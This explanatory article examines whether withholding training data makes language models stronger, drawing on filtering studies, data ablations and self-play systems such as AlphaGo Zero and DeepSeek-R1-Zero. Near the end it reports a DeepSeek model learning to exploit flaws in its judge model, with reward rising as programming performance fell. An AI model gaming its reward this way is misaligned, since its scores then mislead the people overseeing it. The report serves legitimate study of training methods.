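# Does restricting a model's training data make it more capable or more adaptive?

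## What it means to withhold training data, and how its effect is measured

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its abilities come mostly from the text its developers train it on, which they have always chosen with some care. They remove spam and duplicates and decide how much computer code to include, and some now leave out subjects they consider dangerous. Withholding training data means leaving material out on purpose, for safety, for quality, or to study what a model can work out from the rest. Some people expect this to backfire, with the model becoming stronger in other areas or finding a way around the gap. How plausible that is depends a good deal on when in training the gap arises.

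### From pretraining to deployment

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. The model works through a very large collection of text (a corpus) and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is the unit of text a model reads and predicts, usually a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token which actually came next gets a higher probability. The loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. For a text of T tokens,

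loss = −(1/T) × Σ log P(token t, given all the tokens before it),

where the sum runs over every token in the text. Lower is better. A model that gave the correct token a probability of 0.9 incurs a loss of about 0.1 on that token; at a probability of 0.01 the loss is 4.6.

The stages after pretraining are short by comparison. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents them in unusual detail, since the Allen Institute for AI released this family of models together with its training data. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining then used 100 billion tokens of material chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and the next stage used 50 or 100 billion tokens to extend the length of text the model can handle. Next came fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and then tuning on pairs of better and worse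 answers. In reinforcement learning, the last stage, the model writes its own answers and a reward score determines which of them training makes more likely. For the larger of the two models, training through the long-text stage took about 47 days and the remaining stages took about nine.

Once deployed, a model may work as an agent, acting over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) points out that pretraining text contains almost no examples of such work. Developers therefore have to supply them later.

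Information can be withheld or removed at several stages. Data filtering removes chosen material before training begins, and developers already use it for safety, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes. A fine-tuning set can leave out examples of a behaviour, and reinforcement learning can proceed without human demonstrations. A developer who finds unwanted knowledge in a finished model can try to remove it, which is called unlearning. Whoever deploys an agent can deny it access to a file or a search engine. In each case, the model may regain the ability through later training on relevant data, which is called relearning. The amount of training this takes is a fair measure of how far the model was from having the ability.

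### Four claims about what withholding does

The expectation that withholding data will backfire combines four claims that need different evidence. The mildest is that the model gets better overall. The amount of training is limited, so every token of poor text takes the place of a token of good text. But this effect is limited too, because removing a twentieth of a corpus frees only enough training to cover the rest about 5 per cent more. A large overall gain would require the removed text to have harmed the model, or the replacement text (whatever fills the place of removed data so that the total amount of training stays the same) to be much better than average.

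A narrower version of the claim is that withholding one subject improves a model in neighbouring subjects, so that removing medicine, for example, would improve its biology. Researchers call the subject in which they want the model to be weak the forget domain, and the subjects in which it should keep its ability the retain domain. The freed training might well improve a neighbouring subject, particularly if the replacement text comes from that subject. But neighbouring subjects also share content, so removing medicine removes some biology too, which would tend to make the model worse at biology.

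Another claim is that the model fills in what the developers removed, because related text carries some of the same information. In the best-known demonstration, *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned a language model on a corpus that contained only distances between an unnamed city and other, named cities. The model could then state that the unnamed city was Paris and answer further questions on that basis, without writing out any reasoning. The model did infer the answer from scattered hints, but the case was favourable because the fine-tuning data contained nothing but hints, and the model presumably knew Paris well from its pretraining and had only to identify it. Reconstructing a whole missing subject from traces in other text is much harder.

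A model can also appear to have filled in withheld material because of leakage or guessing. Leakage occurs when withheld material reaches the model through mislabelled or overlooked data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned some basic French from occasional French phrases in its English training documents. Guessing is illustrated by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked a model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They attribute this partly to tests that give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing can only help the score. Fluent answers about a withheld subject are therefore evidence that the model has recovered it only if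 they are right more often than guesses would be.

The boldest claim about restricting training data is that it makes a model seek workarounds, which are other routes an agent takes to its goal when information or a tool is withheld. A model would do this only if it had a goal that the missing information would serve, and pretraining alone does not give it that kind of goal.

### What the loss can and cannot reward

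Suppose a developer deletes every page about tides from a corpus. The loss is summed only over the remaining tokens, so training neither penalizes the model for not knowing the deleted pages nor rewards it for looking for them. Every training step is the same as it would be on the same files in a world where nobody had ever written about tides, so the resulting model's behaviour cannot be a response to the deletion.

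The model also could not obtain the withheld data itself, because during pretraining the next token is fixed whatever the model predicts, and no prediction can bring in a new document. The online essay *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls such training "consequence-blind". It favours computation that looks ahead, for instance when the text is a chess game and the next move depends on the replies to it, but not predictions that would change what comes later. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, base a safety case on a stricter form of this property. They propose a system whose training depends only on a fixed dataset and prior assumptions, with no feedback from the effects of its own outputs, and argue that there is no direct reason for such training to select for systems that steer events.

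The argument has limits, because the remaining text may refer to the missing text. For example, a sailing manual may contain the instruction "consult the tide tables", or a bibliography may list a book that the corpus lacks. A model can learn from these references that tides exist and that people write about them. If knowing about tides helps predict when the boats in a novel run aground, then training the model to lower its loss on the novel favours inferring something about tides. Pretraining can thus favour inferring missing facts, but only as far as the remaining text depends on them.

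A second qualification is that people in books and on forums look things up, ask around and evade censors, and a model that predicts their words well must capture something of this behaviour. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that pretraining on human text leads models to imitate human drives. Such a disposition could appear once the model has a task. But it would come from the text that remained after filtering, so an unfiltered model would have it too. Text written by earlier models is a further complication, because training data that include it are not wholly independent of how models like the one being trained behave.

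Reinforcement learning is different because the model is optimised over "its own outputs" (*Controllable AI*, 2026), and what it does affects its score. In *MMSearch-R1*, Wu, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer questions about images and let it search the web up to twice per question. A correct answer earned a reward, which was smaller if the model had searched, and a wrong answer earned nothing for accuracy. The model learned to answer from memory where it could and to search where its memory fell short, and it made over 30 per cent fewer searches than a larger comparison system that always searched. If a fact is withheld from such a model, a correct answer still earns a reward, so training favours whatever behaviour recovers the fact. An agent with an assigned task is in a similar position even without further training, because its instructions supply the goal. Workarounds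 are a serious possibility in both settings, and experiments on them should be run there.

### The design of a data ablation

The standard way to test the other three claims is a data ablation, an experiment that trains matched models with and without some data to measure the data's effect. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is a good example. It tests what happens when a model never reads certain biology relevant to weapons. All the models had the same architecture, with 6.9 billion parameters, and trained on 550 billion tokens. Because filtering left less text, the filtered models needed slightly more than one epoch, or complete pass through the data, to reach that count. For one version, the last 50 billion tokens also included replacement text, made up of documents that a keyword list had flagged as suspect but a more careful classifier had cleared. This kept the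 share of scientific writing roughly constant. Without it, a weaker result in biology might have meant only that the model had read less science.

O'Brien and colleagues also divide their tests into groups. One covers the forget domain, another covers ordinary high-school and college biology, where collateral damage would appear first, and the third is a broad examination with the biological subjects removed. A single average over all three could hide a loss in one area behind a gain in another. The forget-domain questions had four options each, so blind guessing would score 25 per cent, but always picking the longest option scored 46 per cent. The team therefore set aside the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Without this step, an experimenter could easily mistake test-taking skill for knowledge that remained after filtering.

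Some researchers report loss on fresh text instead of test scores. Rathi and Radford convert this loss into an effective compute slowdown, which is the compute used to train the filtered model divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on the forget domain. If the unfiltered model would need a fiftieth of the compute, the slowdown is fifty. The slowdown is calculated from loss curves and does not by itself establish which questions the model can answer.

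Chance complicates these comparisons. Two runs with identical data and settings still differ if they use different random seeds (the seed is the number that fixes the starting values and the order of the examples). In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), repeated fine-tuning runs varied about twice as much as the usual margin of error for a 1,000-question test, which was 3.4 percentage points either way. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) sets a sensible threshold, counting a difference when it is at least about twice the standard deviation of the difference between two runs that vary only in the seed. Few can afford the repeated runs this requires for large models, so small gains from a single pair of models deserve some suspicion.

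Small pilot experiments take less compute but can give misleading results. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, looked for the best blend of ordinary web text and a small, high-quality source. The model trains on the small source only once or twice in a short pilot but many times in the full run, where the extra passes help less. For their largest model, a pilot with a sixteenth of the tokens gave an estimate of the best share of web text that was off by 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they shrank both sources in proportion, so that the number of repetitions matched the full run, the error fell to 0.10.

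### A worked example

In a hypothetical corpus of 100 billion tokens, 5 billion are about astronomy. The experimenters delete the astronomy text and must decide whether and how to replace it. Astronomy is the forget domain, physics is a closely related subject, and law is an unrelated one.

| Run | Training text | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 95 billion general, 5 billion astronomy | 100 billion |
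| Shrunken | 95 billion general | 95 billion |
| Repeating | 95 billion general, 5 billion of it read twice | 100 billion |
| Added physics | 95 billion general, 5 billion of new physics | 100 billion |
| Swap control | 90 billion general, 5 billion astronomy, 5 billion of new physics | 100 billion |

The shrunken run has no astronomy text and 5 per cent less training than the full run. If the resulting model does slightly worse at law, the shorter training may explain the whole drop. If it does better, it has improved despite the shorter training, so the astronomy text was probably doing harm. To separate the two changes, the experimenters could train another model after deleting 5 billion tokens at random.

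The repeating run restores the token count by showing the model some text twice, which does little harm. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) reports that a token on its second reading is worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. When half of a model's training came from text it read twice, the loss rose by a very small amount, at most 0.004 bits per byte, and in the invented example only a tenth of the training is of this kind. The repeats do have to be spread out, since replaying each portion of the data several times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Chai and Xiong measured only loss, in models of at most 2 billion parameters, but the effect was small enough to leave a wide margin for error. So if the repeating run does clearly worse than the full run in physics, repetition is unlikely to be the cause, and the astronomy text was probably helping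 the model with physics. If the repeating run does better in physics and law, that supports the claim that withholding this subject from this corpus improves the model.

Suppose instead that the run with added physics beats the full run in physics. The gain could come from removing astronomy, or simply from the 5 billion extra tokens of physics the model has read. The swap control tests this by adding the same new physics but removing 5 billion tokens of general text instead of the astronomy. We can attribute a gain to the removal of astronomy only if the run without astronomy beats the swap control.

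Astronomy scores help show whether the model fills the gap in its training data. If the run with added physics answers more astronomy questions correctly than the repeating run, the physics text has made up for some of the missing content, either because the model inferred answers from it or because it contained them. To tell which, the experimenters have to search the training text for passages that state the answers outright. The five runs don't test whether a model finds workarounds. To test that, the experimenters would have to give the finished models an astronomy problem and some tools, block the obvious source, and record what each model does next.

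## Deleting low-quality web text

Routine cleaning of web pages is the clearest case in which less data gives a better model. Developers take much of their pretraining text from the web, where useful writing is mixed with advertisements, menus, lists of keywords and garbled pages. In two well-documented cases, researchers discarded over 90% of the text they had collected, and models trained on the rest scored higher on tests. These results seem to strongly support the mildest claim about withholding data, that it makes a model better overall, though how far they support it depends on how the filters work and what the comparisons hold fixed.

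### How to build a quality filter

In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) started from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They removed adult sites, non-English pages, duplicates and badly formatted text, which left a corpus of 15 trillion tokens called FineWeb. They then made a much smaller corpus, FineWeb-Edu, by keeping only the pages with educational value.

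They had Llama 3 70B, a large language model from Meta, score a sample of 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The instructions stressed grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that the model would not favour highly technical pages, such as the abstracts of research papers.

Running such a large model over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so the team trained a small one to imitate its scores. An existing embedding model turned each page into a list of numbers that represents its content. The team then fitted a linear regression to predict the score from those numbers, using 410,000 of the labelled pages. When tested on the other 50,000, it had an F1 score of 82 per cent for identifying pages that deserved at least a 3. (F1 combines the share of selected pages that were right with the share of the right pages that were selected.) The team scored all of FineWeb, which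 took 6,000 hours of processor time, and kept the pages with a score of 3 or more. These came to 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9 per cent of the corpus. A sister dataset with a cut-off of 2 is much larger, at 5.4 trillion tokens, according to *GneissWeb* (2025).

In *DataComp-LM* (DCLM), Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) filtered web pages using examples of good text instead of scores. They trained a simple classifier, which looks only at words and pairs of words, on about 400,000 documents. Half were random web pages, and the other half were good examples from a collection of instructions with answers and from popular posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. After basic cleaning, they kept the tenth of the pages that most resembled the good examples. This left 3.8 trillion tokens, less than 2 per cent of the 240 trillion in the raw crawl.

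### What the filters gained

To test FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each corpus. Filtering raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school, university and professional subjects, from 33 to 37 per cent. The score on ARC, a set of school science questions, rose from 46 to 57 per cent.

Li and colleagues report an average over 22 tests, scaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 28.8 billion training tokens, their classifier raised this average from 27.5 to 30.2. With 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion tokens, keeping the top 10 per cent of pages gave 41.0, keeping the top 15 per cent gave 39.8, and keeping the top 20 per cent gave 38.7. To check whether the filter had simply favoured pages that contain the test questions,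 they deleted passages that matched MMLU questions and retrained the model. Its MMLU score went from 51.8 to 52.7 per cent, so this kind of leakage does not explain the gain.

Those models are small and old by current standards, but newer studies show the same pattern. In *TBDFiltering* (2026), Gemma 3 models trained on 172 billion filtered tokens did better across eight common tests than models trained on a random sample. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi and colleagues (2025) ranked web pages by their similarity to questions from ten standard tests. Models trained on the top tenth needed about a fifth of the compute to match models trained without the filter.

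In a separate comparison, small models were trained on combinations of published training recipes and public corpora from 2019 to 2025 to estimate the effect of all improvements in data. Better data reduced the compute needed to reach the same test scores by a factor of about 12, while better architectures and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The largest runs used only 10^19 FLOPs (arithmetic operations). The newer corpora also drew on wider crawls and better text extraction from web pages, so filtering accounts for only part of the twelvefold gain.

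### Why the filtered model does better

In each of these experiments, the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same number of tokens, so the filter only determined which pages those tokens came from. A model trained on 350 billion tokens of unfiltered FineWeb gets a random fortieth of the dataset, while with the filter all of its tokens come from the higher-quality pages. Each training step with the filter therefore teaches the model more of what the tests measure.

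"Better" has a narrow meaning here. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, point out that a classifier trained to tell good examples from ordinary web pages ranks a page x by a ratio:

(probability of x among the good examples) / (probability of x in the crawl).

A page can thus score well by being unlike the rest of the web, even if it is not very typical of the good examples. The filter worked mainly by removing noise. When the team trained models with 350 million parameters on text filtered more and more strictly, scores on a science test generally rose. For most sets of good examples, though, the models' loss on the examples themselves fell at first and then rose again. For two of these sets, the strictest filters left the model worse at predicting the examples than a model trained on unfiltered text.

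Filtering also helps some abilities more than others. Mizrahi and colleagues found that it cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 10.4 on the easier ARC questions but only 1.8 on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. They suggest that facts are concentrated in particular documents, which a filter can find, while ordinary language skill is spread across nearly all text.

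### When the good text runs out

A strict filter leaves a small corpus, which a long training run must then repeat. Goyal, Maini and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), using models that match images with captions. A standard filter kept about 10 per cent of a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs. When training covered 128 million examples, counting repeats, the filtered data gave an average accuracy 7.5 points higher than the full pool. Past 450 million examples, when the model had seen each filtered pair more than 30 times, the full pool gave higher accuracy.

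Their explanation starts from a standard formula for the error y after n training examples,

y = a·n^b + d,

where d is the error that no amount of training removes and b is a negative number. The further b is below zero, the more useful the data. They assume that repetition shrinks b, so that after k repeats it has fallen to b × (1/2)^(k/τ), where τ is the number of repeats that halves it. Good data start with a stronger b but lose it sooner, because a small set comes round more often. At some point a poor page the model has never seen teaches it more than another reading of a good one.

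Language models tolerate repeated training data fairly well. Training on the same text twice did almost no harm in tests by Chai and Xiong. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) compared ten passes over the DCLM corpus with a single pass over the ten-times-larger corpus from which Li and colleagues had selected it. The smaller corpus gave better results at every compute budget they tried, provided they increased weight decay, a setting that pulls the model's parameters towards zero and discourages memorisation. For their largest model, with 12.6 billion parameters, doubling the weight decay raised the score after ten passes from 48.9 to 52.3. A single pass over ten times as much DCLM text scored 55.0, so repetition still did some harm. Fang and colleagues expect the larger corpus to give better results when compute is plentiful and data scarce.

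Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested that situation. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from the raw crawl, applied five filters to it, and trained models of several sizes on the raw sample and each filtered version for as many passes as helped. At low compute, the raw sample was the worst of the six datasets. For models with 330 million parameters or more, it eventually gave a lower loss than any of the filtered versions, even though the loss was averaged over three cleaner collections, including FineWeb-Edu. For a model with 15 million parameters, the raw sample never gave a lower loss than four of the five filtered versions.

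They then added junk to the sample. Strings of random letters did little harm to larger models, and extra web pages with their words shuffled helped them, presumably because a shuffled page still shows which words occur together. So poor text mostly wastes training steps and does little lasting damage to a model with enough capacity and time. However, the filter that keeps only English text removed 72 per cent of the sample, so much of what the stricter filters delete is text in other languages, not junk.

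The larger the pool of text, the more passes over it a model needs before raw text overtakes filtered text. With a model of 1 billion parameters, the raw text overtook a moderately filtered version after about one pass over the 670-million-token sample, three passes over a sample of 2 billion, and ten over a sample of 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues project from such measurements that the full crawl of 240 trillion tokens would overtake its filtered version at around 10^30 FLOPs, some 2,000 times the roughly 5 × 10^26 they estimate for the largest pretraining runs so far. By this estimate, filtering still helps the largest models, but the projection extends results from 10 billion tokens to a pool 24,000 times larger.

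Mizrahi and colleagues found a similar trend when no text was repeated. The best share of text to keep rose from about 3 per cent at 10^20 FLOPs to 30 per cent at 10^23, roughly as the fourth root of compute. If their formula held indefinitely, the best share would reach 100 per cent at about 4 × 10^25 FLOPs, which is well within the reach of current developers. But that is far beyond the range they measured, and the share rose much more slowly when they kept the model's size fixed and trained it for longer. Their starting corpus had also already been partly cleaned. The two projections are therefore compatible, as the strict final filter may stop helping much before basic cleaning does. None of these studies trained a model close in size to the largest current ones, so the answer for those models is an extrapolation.

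The ranking of filters also changes with scale. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained over 2,000 models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on 23 versions of web text. The version that gave the lowest loss at small scale often didn't at larger scale, and the best version depended on whether compute, data or model size was the limiting resource.

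### What the filters cost

FineWeb-Edu has a larger share of text about education, history and politics than FineWeb, and a smaller share about business, law, entertainment, travel and property. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu was better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and computer code. It was worse at predicting general web text, Reddit posts and tweets in African-American English, styles that the filter had made rarer.

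The DCLM filter also had drawbacks. Mizrahi and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 1.4 trillion tokens, with and without the DCLM classifier. The classifier raised the MMLU score from 54.6 to 63.1 per cent, but the average over ten tests rose only from 63.3 to 64.8. Scores on everyday physical reasoning and two sets of trivia questions fell slightly.

Filtering for one ability can leave a model much weaker in others. When the same team selected pages that resembled WinoGrande questions, the model scored 27.7 per cent on MMLU, barely above guessing. It scored 53.0 per cent when the pages were selected to resemble MMLU questions. Selecting for all ten tests produced the best average on those tests, but the resulting model scored 44.2 on 39 others, compared with 46.3 for a model trained on data from the general-purpose DCLM filter.

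### Selection or restriction

Removing text does not appear to be beneficial in itself. Li and colleagues compared seven filters on the same cleaned web text, and three of them produced models no better than one trained without further filtering.

| Filter | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further filtering | 27.5 |
| Pages that many other pages link to | 26.1 |
| Removal of pages with similar meaning | 27.1 |
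| Classifier on page embeddings | 27.2 |
| A language model's judgement of usefulness | 28.6 |
| Text that a small model predicts easily | 29.0 |
| Text where a small model's top guesses are confident | 29.2 |
| Classifier on words and word pairs | 30.2 |

Ardalani and colleagues also found that keeping only heavily linked pages did not beat the unfiltered text. The choice of examples used to teach a classifier what good text looks like matters as much as the type of filter. When Li and colleagues replaced their examples with Wikipedia articles, the larger model's score fell from 41.0 to 35.7, below the 36.9 they got with a standard cleaned corpus and no classifier.

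Penedo and colleagues found an even clearer example while removing duplicates. They worked backwards from the newest snapshot of the web and deleted any page that also appeared in a later one. This removed 90 per cent of the text in a snapshot from 2013, because pages worth keeping online tended to reappear. The remaining tenth had more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords than the deleted text. They trained one model on each part of the snapshot, and the model trained on the deleted text did better.

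The evidence therefore supports the claim that a model with a limited training budget improves when better text replaces worse text. It gives no reason to expect a gain from removing text for other reasons, such as because it is dangerous, if that text is as informative as its replacement.

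## Training game-playing and reasoning systems without human examples

The best-known evidence that human data can limit a system comes from the board game Go. The AI company DeepMind first trained its program AlphaGo to imitate moves from human games, and in March 2016 the program beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games and beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues argued in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017) that expert data may limit the performance of systems that learn from it, while a system that learns from its own experience can in principle exceed human ability. In a commentary quoted in Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), the computer scientist Satinder Singh wrote that such systems "can perform much better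 than those that rely on human expertise".

### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes a board position and its recent history, and produces a probability p for each possible move and an estimate v, between −1 and 1, of who will win. Its parameters start random, so both outputs are useless at first.

Before each move, the search runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. It favours moves that the network considers likely or that have led to good positions in earlier simulations, and it uses v to judge the positions it reaches. The number of times the search tries each move gives a second set of move probabilities, π. These are usually much better than p because they rest on looking ahead. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends and the rules determine the winner, z, which is 1 for a win and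 −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small term that discourages large parameters. The first part improves the network's estimate of who will win, and the second moves its move probabilities towards those of the search. A better network makes the next round of searches stronger, which gives the network better moves to learn from.

This cycle can start from random play because every game of Go can be scored. Even random moves produce a winner, so the earliest games already contain some information about which positions are good. The program lacked only human games and advice on strategy. Its developers gave it the exact rules, including the legal moves and the scoring, so the search could simulate any continuation without error.

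AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it won a 100-game match against that version. A larger network then trained for 40 days on 29 million games and beat AlphaGo Master, a program that had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online, by 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered professionals' standard corner sequences and later came to prefer previously unknown variants. It learned "ladders", long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early, only late in training.

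### Whether the human games did harm

The two programs in the 100–0 match also had different designs, so the result does not isolate the effect of training on human games. Silver and colleagues measured the design changes separately by training several networks on the same self-play games. A newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, where a 200-point lead means a 75 per cent chance of winning. Merging two networks into one added about 600 more. In the developers' own tournament, the final AlphaGo Zero finished 1,446 points ahead of the version that had beaten Lee, so the new design may account for much of the gap.

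The researchers also ran a fairer comparison by training a network of the same design to predict moves in human games. It correctly predicted the professional's move in 54.3 per cent of test positions, against 49.0 per cent for the self-taught network. Despite predicting human moves less accurately, the self-taught player was beating the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training.

This result is good evidence that imitating human games limits how well a network can play, although the limit was presumably lower here because the games came from amateurs. It is much weaker evidence that learning from human games does lasting harm, since the human-trained network never went on to learn from self-play. AlphaGo Master is a closer test of lasting harm because it started from human games and then learned by the same self-play method as AlphaGo Zero. But it also used hand-designed descriptions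 of the board and quick simulated games, either of which could have contributed to its 89–11 loss to AlphaGo Zero. Silver and colleagues report no pair of self-play runs that differ only in whether they began with human games.

### StarCraft without human games

DeepMind tested the removal of human data more directly in StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time. Removing human data badly weakened the system. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, which first learned to imitate players from 971,000 recorded games. Imitation alone put it above 84 per cent of ranked human players. It then played against a large pool of past and present versions of itself for 44 days, and ended up above 99.8 per cent of ranked players.

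This second stage also used human data. Training penalized AlphaStar for departing from the imitation-trained model's choices and, in some games, rewarded it for following a strategy taken from a human game. The team measured what each use of human data contributed in shorter experiments limited to one map and one of the game's three races.

| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Self-play with no human data | 149 |
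| Imitation of human games only | 936 |
| Self-play starting from imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

On this scale, a program that never acts is rated 0 and the game's built-in "very easy" opponent is rated 418, so the system trained without human data was worse than the very easy opponent. Training freely after imitation gained only 84 points over imitation alone. Adding a penalty for departing from human play gained another 380, so human games were useful throughout training as well as at the start.

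Vinyals and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of discovering strategies. A system that has learned to fight with ground units will use aircraft badly when it first builds them and lose more often, so training discourages it from building them. Using aircraft well takes a precise series of actions over thousands of steps, and AlphaStar had about 10^26 possible choices at each step, so random variation is very unlikely to produce the right series.

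A win is as clear-cut in StarCraft as in Go, but random play is much less likely to produce one. A StarCraft player has to destroy all of the opponent's buildings to win, whereas a game of Go has a winner however badly both sides play. AlphaStar also did not use search to improve on its first choice of move, because a player sees only part of the map and cannot simulate the future exactly. In the ablation, self-play did not make up for the missing human games within the limit of 10^10 steps, though a much longer run without human data might have done better.

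### Reasoning without worked solutions

Language models have even more possible outputs than a StarCraft player has actions, but pretraining makes sensible outputs far more likely than random ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek relied on this to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025). Guo and colleagues skipped the usual fine-tuning on worked solutions before reinforcement learning because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried.

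They gave the model problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic, and told it to write out its reasoning and then an answer. Simple rules checked the answer and its format but placed no value on the reasoning itself. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts, and training compared each attempt's reward r with the others:

advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

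Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and right answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so the method needs a model that already answers correctly some of the time.

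During this stage of training, DeepSeek's model improved its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although no one had given it examples of such checking during this stage. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent.

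DeepSeek-R1-Zero's base model had already learned from many human examples before reinforcement learning began. According to the paper's supplement, it was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books, with a large amount of mathematics and code. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The supplement says this material enabled the model to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could then select. "Zero" therefore means only that the developers left out the worked solutions normally added after pretraining. The problems, including 26,000 questions from mathematics exams and competitions, and most of the reference answers also came from people.

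The results depended heavily on the starting model. When the team tried the same approach on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, their AIME scores did not improve meaningfully, and their longer answers became repetitive. Models with 32 billion parameters or more did improve. The team also tried a tree search modelled on AlphaGo's, but it failed because text has too many possible continuations and it was hard to train a network to judge a half-finished answer.

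### Why DeepSeek put examples back

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-answer. The model was also weak at tasks its reinforcement learning hadn't covered, such as writing and following detailed instructions. DeepSeek therefore trained the released model, DeepSeek-R1, on a few thousand worked examples before reinforcement learning. In the supplement, DeepSeek describes the motive as "primarily product-driven", since users prefer a conversational style and reasoning in one language.

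Most of these examples began as R1-Zero's own solutions. The team kept the correct and readable ones, which people and another language model then rewrote. The team followed this with further rounds of reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, using about 800,000 examples in the later fine-tuning stage.

| Test | R1-Zero | After the first examples | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 79.8 |
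| Chinese mathematics olympiad 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 78.8 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 75.8 | 66.1 | 71.5 |
| Following instructions | 46.6 | 71.7 | 83.3 |

The first examples made the model much better at following instructions but much worse at mathematics, a drop Guo and colleagues attribute to the small number of examples. Later training raised the AIME score above its level before the drop, but the final model still scored lower than R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad and the science questions. This gives some support to the idea that imposing a human style of reasoning reduces performance. So does a separate experiment on a smaller model, in which a reward for keeping to one language slightly lowered its programming score. But the final R1 differs from R1-Zero in many ways, and its first examples were edited machine solutions, so the comparison cannot show whether human solutions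 limit a model.

DeepSeek also needed examples for tasks whose answers can't be scored reliably. No simple rule can measure the quality of an essay, for example, so the team used another model to judge the answers. When trained this way for too long, DeepSeek's model learned to exploit flaws in the judge. In one run, its reward kept rising while its performance on programming problems fell. The team used this kind of reward only in the last 400 steps of training.

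### Removing the questions as well

Unlike R1-Zero, *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also withholds human-written problems. A pretrained language model invents programming tasks and then solves them. The model writes a short program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program to obtain the correct output. The model then has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or reconstruct the program from examples of inputs and outputs. The interpreter checks each answer.

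The model also earns a reward for inventing useful tasks. If it solves a task in a fraction s of its attempts, the reward is 1 − s, unless it always or never solves the task, in which case the reward is 0. The reward for a task it solves a quarter of the time is therefore 0.75. This encourages difficult but solvable tasks, and the difficulty can rise as the model improves.

Two models with 7 billion parameters gained 10.9 and 15.2 percentage points on mathematics tests after practising only on programming tasks they had made themselves. Across mathematics and programming, the method scored an average of 1.8 points higher than earlier systems trained on tens of thousands of human-selected problems. Average gains rose with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. Like R1-Zero, these models had already learned from human text and code during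 pretraining, so the result does not show that a model could learn to reason from an interpreter alone.

### What replaced the human examples

In each successful case, the developers replaced the human examples they withheld with a large amount of new information. AlphaGo Zero learned from the results of millions of games. R1-Zero trained on 512 answers at each of 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million scored answers, and the Absolute Zero models used a code interpreter to check every task. Guo and colleagues expect such methods to surpass people at any task whose results a machine can reliably check. However, a reliable score is not enough if the system almost never does anything that earns a reward, as happened in StarCraft.

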